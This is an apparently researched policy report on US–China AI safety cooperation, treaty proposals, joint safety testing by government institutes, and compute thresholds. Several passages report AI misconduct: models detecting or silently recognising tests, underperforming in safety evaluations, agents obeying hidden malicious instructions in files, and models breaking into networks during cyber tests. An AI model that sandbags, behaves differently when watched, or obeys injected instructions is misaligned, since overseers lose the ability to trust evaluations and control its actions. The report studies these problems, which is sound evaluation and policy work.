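The two approaches can also support each other. One participant in the July discussion thought the UN could coordinate existing institutions instead of creating new rules. The EU's Code offers a more concrete link, because it directs developers to use officially endorsed guidance from the International Network of AI safety institutes when they identify risks. A small group of technical bodies could therefore influence what companies do to comply with European law. The United States and China could also adopt the Code's reporting deadlines for their incident channel without joining any European arrangement.

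The EU is renewing its push for a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and hopes that the Democrats' victory in the November midterms will make agreement easier. Von der Leyen sees an opportunity to discuss global rules with the new Congress, though she expects it to take time. Congress could pass a testing law similar to Europe's, but it cannot negotiate a pact in place of the president, who has told the UN that he rejects one.

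## Technical exchange or binding treaty

The pact that the EU wants would be among the most binding of the possible agreements, while the US–China dialogue is among the least. Analysts outside government disagree about how binding an agreement the two powers should seek. Some want experts from both countries to share information without making any commitments. Others want a treaty that halts the training of more capable models. Sceptics think any binding deal with China would leave the United States worse off.

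### Exchange without negotiation

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, make the most modest proposal, which is for technical officials from both countries to meet regularly and share how they test models and reduce the risks they find. The talks would involve no reciprocal concessions and would not aim for a treaty or shared norms. They would first cover cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and reliability failures, such as defective code, that could damage critical infrastructure.

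MacCarthy and Schonander assume that both governments already want to solve these problems and will act in their own interest on what they learn. They also assume that trust is too low for a bargain, and that attempting one would turn the meetings into an argument about chips. Their agenda therefore excludes export controls, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to restrict open-weight releases. They cite the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as their precedent, arguing that neither government made its restraint depend on the other's and that the two negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement.

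Sheehan, at the Carnegie Endowment, calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". He does not expect American officials to believe Chinese counterparts who say they take a risk very seriously. But he argues that it often becomes clear during a dialogue whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and worked on safeguards. He also thinks Americans could learn from China's experience of registering and testing models, without copying its censorship.

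Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, is more specific about what to share. The United States and China could discuss how to organise red teams, the testers who try to make a model misbehave, but should not reveal how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data or what specialist biological knowledge they feed into them. Singer thinks China is more ready for this conversation than it was in 2024. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has since developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's.

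The success of talks depends heavily on who attends. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva meeting on the United States sending technical experts while China sent political officials, which let the discussion drift towards trade. They want each government to send senior officials and experts together.

Parallel action works best when the country that takes a precaution also gets the benefit. A government that stops its own companies from releasing a tool for designing pathogens protects its citizens from that tool, even if its rival does nothing. Parallel action works badly when the precaution is to slow down, because a country that does so alone may just fall behind. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, and says governments would then have to adapt quickly.

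### Defined dangers and working groups

Some analysts want the two governments to start discussing a slowdown in AI development now. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) takes its title from an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies urged the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. The letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed, did not explain how. Before the September talks, the think tank proposed five outcomes, of which the governments achieved at most two.

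| Proposed result | What the governments had announced by the end of September |
|---|---|
| A direct line for urgent safety concerns | Agreement to set one up |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing development | Nothing |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | Another round of the general dialogue by November |
| A joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public | Nothing |
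| A joint statement by Trump and Xi on loss of control | Separate summit statements |

In a post, China's state broadcaster sought to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress considers this distinction the right starting point. The line would be hard to draw because the same ability can fall on both sides. A model that finds software flaws is both a valuable product and a weapon, so negotiators would have to agree on how much of that ability is too much.

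The think tank bases its case on self-interest rather than the trust that others would want. It argues that an AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and that Beijing probably sees an American company in a hurry as the most likely source. This is a guess about Chinese thinking, though Xi's calls for human control are consistent with it. On the American side, Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", which leaves open what he would do if China were willing to.

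Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recommends starting with working groups on one or two subjects. For a September 2026 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, he asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial US–China dialogues to rate twelve possible topics on their value and on the chance that government talks could make progress on them. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. When Kimmel combined the two ratings, nuclear risk, chemical and biological threats, biosecurity controls on models, and non-state actors all scored well.

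The poll had only thirteen respondents, mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, so it shows little more than the opinions of experienced people. But the former officials had reasons to be pessimistic. China suspended several dialogues in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to use an existing crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. An AI incident channel could fail in the same way.

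In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) goes further than either of these proposals, calling for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. She argues that the pact would not require trust. Each side would still need enough confidence that the other was also under restraint, and this requirement brings her position close to that of treaty supporters.

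### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted a full treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Superintelligence, in the researchers' sense of the word, could kill everyone, and even a 10% chance of that is unacceptable.
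2. Researchers do not know how to align such a system, or make it pursue the goals people intend, and are not on course to learn in time.
3. Nobody can predict how much training will produce dangerous abilities, so a limit has to leave a wide margin.
4. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, somebody else would catch up, probably within a couple of years.

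Anyone who accepts all four claims has good reason to want a global halt. The first two are the most disputed. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. The survey shows that many experts share the worry, but not that they are right.

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only approved methods. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Existing models could stay in use, but the draft bans further training above 10²³ FLOP. These limits are severe, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the 10²⁴ threshold.

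To enforce the limits, governments would gather AI chips into monitored facilities. The rule would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep ownership of their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. The threshold follows from the training limits. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Larger clusters would reach those totals much faster, so governments would register them first.

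| Cluster size, in H100 equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registering all such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The treaty text is stricter than this timetable. It gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, though the drafters estimate that the smallest would take much longer.

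Controlling chips would not be enough, because better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to watch clusters of five chips after one year and single chips within three. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training spread across many sites, and into more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

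The United States and China would run the treaty through a council in which each had a veto. Surprise inspections would need the council's consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory. As a last resort, a country with credible evidence of a violation could sabotage or bomb the data centres involved, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. A nuclear power would probably not keep that promise after an attack on its own soil.

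Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist, and sketch six stages as one possible route:

1. Both leaders declare some uses of AI off limits, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. The governments open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
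4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the halt to work on alignment and on social problems such as unemployment.
6. The world builds superintelligence once it can do so safely.

The incident channel agreed in September 2026 belongs to the second stage, although the governments have not completed the first.

The drafters expect objections about freedom, since governments would monitor both computers and scientists. They reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave control of superintelligence to a few people. They also accept that the United States would give up its lead.

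A more awkward problem is that the draft treaty's 2025 limits may no longer be enough to achieve its aim. The draft restricts training but mostly leaves people free to run existing models, which it treated as safe enough in August 2025. It warned that once AI could do much of the work of AI research, governments would also need more intrusive controls on how AI is used. By September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, a leading developer had said that models were already helping to automate the development of their successors.

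### How a treaty ends

The purpose of a treaty affects how a country should be able to leave it. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, so a country that left with its data centres intact would defeat that purpose. Their draft treaty has no end date and requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that year, the departing country would have to surrender or destroy its covered chips and chipmaking equipment. It could still face an attack afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

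Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats a limit on training as a way to gain time, which leads to easier terms. He surveyed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None specified what achievement would end the treaty, and their provisions on ending mainly covered a country's early withdrawal.

An AI treaty needs a better way to decide when to raise its limit, because a limit that outlasts the danger would waste the technology's benefits. But the obvious conditions have flaws. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. A period without serious incidents is also easy to check, but somebody who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident. Progress in safety research is a more relevant condition, but experts disagree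 about how to measure it.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose the conditions. If governments could not agree on them by the end, they could extend the limit for two years or let it lapse. A country could withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. He based the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so that members could respond if a country outside the treaty began to build one. If no outsider could catch up, he would not include a right to withdraw.

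A four-month notice period makes sense as protection against outsiders, but it reassures members less about each other. The United States and China already have large data centres, so either could give notice and resume training four months later without building anything. Finke assumes that breaking the agreement would mainly damage a country's reputation. The stricter draft tries to prevent this by taking away the chips, but a great power that had decided to leave might refuse to hand them over.

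### The case against signing anything

Sceptics doubt that China would keep its word. The most relevant precedent dates from September 2015, when Xi and Barack Obama, then the US president, promised in Washington that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, recounts that the United States had charged Chinese military officers with hacking the year before and was reportedly preparing sanctions. Two months after the summit, the G20 adopted almost the same wording. The United States later accused China of breaking the promise, and Kimmel calls it "short-lived and unenforceable".

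The lesson depends on why the pledge failed, and Burke offers several explanations. China may never have meant to keep it for long, and may have signed because it was already trying to root out corruption in its army and make its hacking less conspicuous. Xi may have seen it as a personal understanding that ended when Obama left office. The pledge also did not clearly define the line between commercial spying, which it banned, and spying for national security, which both sides accepted. Many technologies have civilian and military uses, so Chinese officials could have classified their theft as national security spying.

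The sceptics are right to expect the same with AI if China never meant to comply. If the wording was the problem, the case supports those who want to define a "genuine security threat" before promising anything. Supporters of a treaty can point out that the pledge included no inspections. The threat of sanctions before the summit also suggests that pressure can at least get a government to sign. Burke gives no count of intrusions before and after the pledge, so his account cannot show whether it reduced theft for a while.

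R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* cites two older arms treaties. Japan left the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934 and built warships freely, after the other members had spent years planning their navies around its limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built one of the largest germ-weapons programmes in history. R Street Institute thinks AI would be harder to police than battleships because it has no equivalent of naval tonnage. Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete* (2024) cites a 2006 agreement that shared the American company Westinghouse's nuclear reactor technology with China. Because that agreement transferred technology, it is a better warning against careless exchange than against mutual limits.

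In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy in the Biden White House, makes the strongest case against seeking a binding agreement now. He argues that China wants above all to catch up, so it would reject any limit that kept it from doing so, and that nobody could verify an agreement anyway. He would first tighten export controls until the American lead grew from about eight months to between 18 and 24 months. China would then have reason to want limits on American AI and to fear the consequences of cheating.

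Few of these sceptics oppose talks. R Street supports crisis hotlines and voluntary norms, and McGuire accepts a dialogue that covers only safety. Their objections therefore do little to weaken the case for the modest proposals, which require no commitments from China. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can benefit from safety talks without trusting China, sharing American models or slowing down.

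Another reply is that the 2015 pledge asked China to give up something profitable, because stolen designs help the thief and harm the victim. A model that helps terrorists make a pathogen also endangers the country that released it, so China has its own reasons to prevent that. This reply works for misuse by third parties but not for a limit on training, where a secret violation might bring a decisive advantage.

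McGuire's own plan is also open to doubt, because he expects China to negotiate once it is far behind but describes its long refusal to accept nuclear arms control with the United States. Kimmel observes that China now seems to be racing for nuclear parity to avoid negotiating from behind. If China treats AI the same way, a wider American lead would make an agreement less likely.

### The facts in dispute

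Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much progress to give up to avoid a small chance of extinction. The rest depends on factual questions about testing, thresholds, data and verification.

The modest proposals depend most on reliable tests. Singer describes testing in both countries as young and largely unstandardised. Exchanging test methods could still improve safety on each side, but it would reveal little about a rival's models if the test results were unreliable.

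Proposals to slow down at an agreed danger point need a threshold that both governments can recognise. Scher and colleagues would rather limit AI systems' abilities, but settle for limiting computation. If better methods keep making computation a poorer guide to those abilities, R Street's remark about tonnage becomes more convincing.

The treaty's supporters care most about training data. Developers would have to give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to all the data used in any training run above 10²² FLOP. This access would help only if the staff could tell whether the data was complete.

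The sharpest disagreement is over verification. McGuire considers an AI agreement impossible to verify under present conditions, which would mean that a treaty restrained only the countries willing to comply. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, think inspectors could verify compliance because frontier training needs thousands of scarce, specialised chips. If so, a secret programme like the Soviet one would be much harder to hide.

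## Whether governments can rely on each other's safety tests

Even a modest exchange between the United States and China would require one government to act on test results it did not produce. Its officials would need to know how the foreign testers reached a result, and have some reason to think their own testers would have reached much the same result. The best evidence on whether this is possible comes from the International Network, which does not include China. Its members, government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, have tested models together since 2024.

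### What two laboratories have to agree on

Two laboratories must first agree on the danger they are testing for. "Cyber capability" might mean finding a flaw in a program or taking over a whole company network, and a model may be good at only one of these. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that outside evaluators define in advance what they are measuring and what they are leaving out.

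The laboratories also need a common set of tasks that models have not seen in training. A model trained on a test's questions, or even on its format, may score higher than it would on an unfamiliar test, so the Network suggests keeping questions or answers private. Testers can also distort a result by adjusting their prompts until the model does well on particular questions, because the final score then partly measures how well the prompts fit those questions. To prevent this, the Network suggests dividing the tasks into three separate groups: two to five tasks for early experiments, 70 to 80% of the total for adjusting the prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final test only.

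Each laboratory has to describe how it elicited the model's abilities, including the prompts, the number of attempts, the amount of reasoning it allowed and whether the model's safeguards were on. The company hosting the model matters too, because the same model can perform differently on two hosts, for instance if one compresses it to save money.

Finally, the laboratories need to use the same scoring rule and report uncertainty in the same way. The scoring rule has to specify how to combine several attempts at one task, because that choice can reverse a result.

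### One attempt or fifty

Two honest laboratories can test the same model on the same task and report different results because they gave it different numbers of attempts. Suppose a model can solve a hacking task in 5% of independent attempts. A laboratory that gives it one attempt has a 95% chance of seeing it fail, and will probably report that the model did not solve the task. A laboratory that gives it 50 attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, of seeing at least one success, and will probably report that the model can solve the task.

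| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 5% | Highest plausible success rate if every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% |
| 50 | 92% | 6% |
| 100 | 99% | 3% |

The last column gives the success rate at which a model would still fail every attempt 5% of the time. A laboratory that sees ten failures in a row therefore cannot rule out that the model succeeds about once in four attempts. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. If they all fail because the same file is missing, 50 attempts provide little more information than one.

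The right scoring rule depends on the threat. The second laboratory's rule is suitable when an attacker can keep trying, but the average success rate is more informative when the first failure would set off an alarm.

The example also shows that a laboratory's failure to elicit an ability from a model is harder to trust than a success. The second laboratory can share the transcript of its successful attempt for anyone with the same model and task to check, but the first has no similar proof that the model lacks the ability. A government that wants to protect a leading national company also has a motive to stop testing early. Other governments can therefore rely more on its report that a model is dangerous than on its report that a model is safe.

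### The joint testing exercises

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the Network's pilot exercise, which tested a single model before the group's first meeting in San Francisco, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

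The third exercise tested AI agents and was the largest of the three. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The United States is not on the list, although the exercise used a version of one hacking test that CAISI had built. The institutes wanted to improve their methods rather than rank products, so they did not name the models.

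Singapore led the half of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It ran two agents, one based on a large closed model and the other on a smaller open-weight one, through 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were direct requests for something harmful. Others were harmless requests that required the agent to read a file containing hidden malicious instructions. On average, the larger model passed 46% of the tasks and the smaller one 23%. These figures come from a single run, so small differences between languages mean little.

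Two other models judged the results and disagreed with human scorers in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The judges were usually too lenient. In one case, a judge detected that an agent had started a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal. The human scorers also sometimes disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent could send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's identity. Governments with different privacy laws might answer that question differently, so a common scoring rule would need legal as well as technical agreement.

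An agent can also score well on safety because it lacks the skill to complete a harmful task. Canadian testers found that the agents often began harmful tasks in Farsi but could not finish them because they struggled with the translated software tools. The testers expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

Britain led the other half of the exercise, on cybersecurity. Institutes from Britain, the EU and Australia tested two open-weight models, which they called E and F, on two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks. All three began with the same settings, including ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then varied some settings to see which ones affected the results.

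Most of these factors made little difference, but the choice of test mattered a great deal. Model E succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts on one test set and about a tenth on the other. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, lowered one model's scores but not the other's. Seah and colleagues identify the affected model as Model E in their results but as Model F in their key findings. The detailed figures support Model E, so a foreign official who had only the key findings would identify the wrong model.

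Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, but AISI found no such plateau when it compared newer models on longer attacks. A limit that is more than enough for a weak model may therefore be too low for a strong one, so a shared protocol cannot rely on one fixed limit.

Faults in the test also affected the results. A keyword search found signs of technical problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. On about half of the tasks in the easier set, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A laboratory that gave a model only one attempt at those tasks would have got results that depended partly on luck, as in the example above.

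The exercise did not measure how closely institutes' results would agree if each built its own test from the same written instructions, which a government would need to know before relying on another's results. Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests itself and sent the output to the other institutes to score. In the cyber tests, the statistical analysis estimated the effects of settings such as temperature, but not the effect of which institute ran the test.

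### The February 2026 consensus

CAISI hosted the Network's members in San Diego in December 2025. The Network dropped "safety" from its name around that time and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In February 2026, the members published what they had agreed on about automated evaluations, in which software or another model scores the answers.

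UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should:

- state the purpose of a test before running it
- describe their methods so that others can repeat the work
- match their elicitation effort to the purpose of the test
- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
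- take steps to make results valid, including estimates of uncertainty
- consider different languages and cultures

The members did not settle whether every test should start from a theory of how harm would occur, what evaluators should do first when resources are short, or how flexible report templates should be. They also left open how to test whole AI systems, which include tools and other software as well as a model, and what information evaluators should share.

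These are sensible rules for running and reporting a test. They do not commit governments to testing for the same threat, using the same tasks or making a minimum number of attempts, and no member promised to accept another's results. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, called the consensus "preliminary" and said CAISI would continue to advocate for American interests in the Network.

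The July guidance turned the consensus into more detailed instructions, building on a draft from NIST. It leaves out much of what governments need to know about frontier models. It does not cover how to test agents, measure a model's tendencies, try to defeat its safeguards, find out how much it helps a person do something dangerous, or interpret results. The members planned to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

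China had no part in the consensus or the exercise on agents, although that exercise included tasks in Mandarin. But the World Internet Conference report, written mainly by Chinese researchers, calls for coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". The Network's guidance is public, so Chinese laboratories can follow it without joining.

### What a good test can still miss

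Two laboratories can follow the same protocol and get the same wrong result, for example if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than it would in ordinary use. In the exercise on agents, testers saw at least seven signs in English that an agent had detected the simulation. One agent made up personal details for a US social security number application, then stressed the need to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

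That agent revealed its suspicion, but the International Network warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that researchers do not yet have a settled way to measure this. Models may also hide abilities, as TC260 warned. Bengio's International AI Safety Report points to evidence that some models have begun to underperform in safety tests, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026).

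Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed the part of the report on misalignment, which means models pursuing unintended aims.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the models' limited abilities are the main reason to think the risk is low, that reason will weaken as the models improve.

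The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much more access to private data for a later review of the risks from AI that automates AI research, but it still had to rely on judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, though it found it plausible that the models had already passed the company's own early-warning level.

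Outsiders can check only part of that judgement. METR could publish its main conclusions in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That is a reasonable commercial concern, but a foreign government would have to take METR's word for much of the case.

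Tests that work for one generation of models can also be too easy for the next. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its own hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks.

Loss of control is the hardest risk to test for, because the danger depends on what a model would do when it thought nobody was testing it. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that companies have no settled way to measure this risk. They report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has made a model safer or just better at those tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) therefore worries that people are discussing verification and auditing before the science can support them. Her concern applies less to dangerous capabilities. If a model breaks into a well-protected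 test network, it can do so whatever it believed about the test. Governments could therefore start to rely on each other's evidence of dangerous capabilities before they can rely on each other's evidence of good behaviour.

### The precedent in chemical safety

Governments have solved a similar problem with chemicals. A company spends about €21.5 million testing one new active ingredient for a pesticide, and would waste much of that money if every country required its own tests. Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, avoid this through Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country follows the OECD's test guidelines and laboratory standards, every other member must accept the data.

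The system took ten years to create. OECD governments began in 1971 by working on individual substances such as mercury, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*. By the mid-1970s they realised they could not keep up with the thousands of new products entering the market, so they developed common test methods. In 1981 they made acceptance of the resulting data legally binding.

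A careless or dishonest laboratory can claim to follow the common methods when it does not, so each country monitors its own laboratories, and inspectors from other countries evaluate each national monitoring programme every ten years. A regulator can therefore rely on a foreign laboratory's inspectors without knowing the laboratory well. A government with good reason to doubt a particular laboratory can ask for information about its compliance, and companies can complain to the OECD if a country rejects a valid study.

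Governments accept only the data, so one can ban a chemical and another can allow it based on the same study. An AI agreement could work the same way and let each government decide how to respond to a test result.

| What supports mutual acceptance | Chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Common methods | Detailed test guidelines | Voluntary guidance that does not yet cover agents |
| Reliable laboratories | National monitoring, which foreign inspectors review | No comparable international system |
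| Duty to accept results | Binding on members since 1981 | None within the International Network |
| A stable thing to test | The substance stays the same | The developer can change the model within weeks |
| Open test methods | Publication does not change the substance | Developers can train a model on a published test |
| Chinese participation | Not among the seven non-members that have fully joined | Not a member of the International Network |

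Governments could supply some of the missing conditions. The Anthropic break-ins that the EU is examining show why laboratory inspections would be especially useful. They happened during cyber tests built by an outside partner. The partner told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake.

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search had missed some transcripts, so the company didn't find a fourth incident until August, while collecting records for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Internet access also affects what a test measures, because a model may be able to look up the answer. An inspector could check whether the test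 environment matched its description before anyone relied on the result.

Other differences come from the technology itself. Unlike a chemical, an AI model can be trained to score well on a known test without becoming safer, and it may recognise when it is being tested. AI tests therefore need regular replacement and some secrecy, both of which make results harder to compare.

The commercial incentive for a common system does apply to AI. The chemical system saves about €309 million a year, according to the OECD's *Testing of chemicals*, and an AI developer that faces separate tests in Washington, London and Brussels would also prefer to test once. China could join later, as countries including India and Brazil joined the chemical system after the OECD opened it to non-members in 1997.

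### Sharing a test without spreading the danger

Sheehan and Singer both want governments to hold back some testing methods. The test questions can also be dangerous, since a set of biology questions with correct answers may show which steps in making a pathogen are hardest and how to complete them. The United States and China would also worry that sharing tests with each other could reveal which attacks their experts know about.

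Canada's AI safety institute addresses this in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry ministry, ISED. According to UK AISI, the institute favours as much transparency as possible about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold hazardous biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber tasks and details of successful attacks on safeguards. Withholding the tasks also keeps them out of future training data. However, it prevents outsiders from repeating the test, although the February consensus says they should in principle be able to.

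The Network's exercise on agents largely avoided this problem by using public tasks and, for the fraud and leakage tests, simulated tools. But a model may have seen public tasks in training, and the simulated tools probably helped some agents realise they were being tested. More realistic private tasks would reduce both problems, but fewer people could check the results.

The United States and China could begin by testing an open-weight model on harmless tasks. Both sides could use identical copies, and neither would have to share a closed model's weights, which would raise separate secrecy problems. Each country's testers would follow the same written protocol without seeing the other's work, then compare scores. If the scores differed by more than the stated uncertainty, the testers could look for the cause without revealing anything dangerous.

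Close agreement in such a trial would show that both laboratories are competent, but not that either would try as hard in a secret test of its own country's best model. The two governments could still use each other's warnings, because a report that a domestic model has succeeded at something dangerous does not depend on proof that the testers tried hard enough.

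## Whether governments can agree on risk thresholds

A warning that a model has succeeded at something dangerous matters more if governments have already agreed how to respond. Several laws and policies set risk thresholds at which someone must act, but the thresholds measure different things and trigger different actions.

### The thresholds in use

| Rule | What crosses the threshold | What follows |
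|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP, or a Commission decision | The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical incidents |
| US Executive Order 14409 | A secret level of cyber ability | The developer may give the government up to 30 days' early access |
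| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | One of five risk grades, set out in the 2025 version | Guidance that does not bind companies |
| Company policies after the 2024 Seoul summit | Abilities that each company defines | Stronger safeguards, or no release |

The European threshold leaves room for judgment. A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", according to the article reproduced in DATUREX's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The Commission can also add a model trained with less compute to the tier if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

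California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Its computation threshold is ten times higher than Europe's and includes computation used for later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law applies only in California, but several leading developers have their headquarters there.

The company thresholds come from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk would become "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below that point. One of the sixteen, Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), was Chinese. The promise is the only entry in the table that commits a developer in advance to stopping, but each company chooses its own stopping point, and no government enforces the promise.

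### Counting the computation

A simple formula gives a good estimate of the computation used in training:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. For each token of text, the model uses each parameter in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

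Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than three times the EU threshold but about a third of California's.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | FLOP | Above EU line? | Above California's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical small model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
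| Hypothetical large model | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Hypothetical very large model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

Two officials could easily reach different estimates for DeepSeek-V3. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. An official who put the total into the formula would get about 6 × 10²⁵ operations and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold. The formula also omits the computation used for reinforcement learning after the main training run, which is now substantial. Governments that agreed on a threshold would still have to agree on which parameters and stages of training to count.

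### Why compute is a weakening guide

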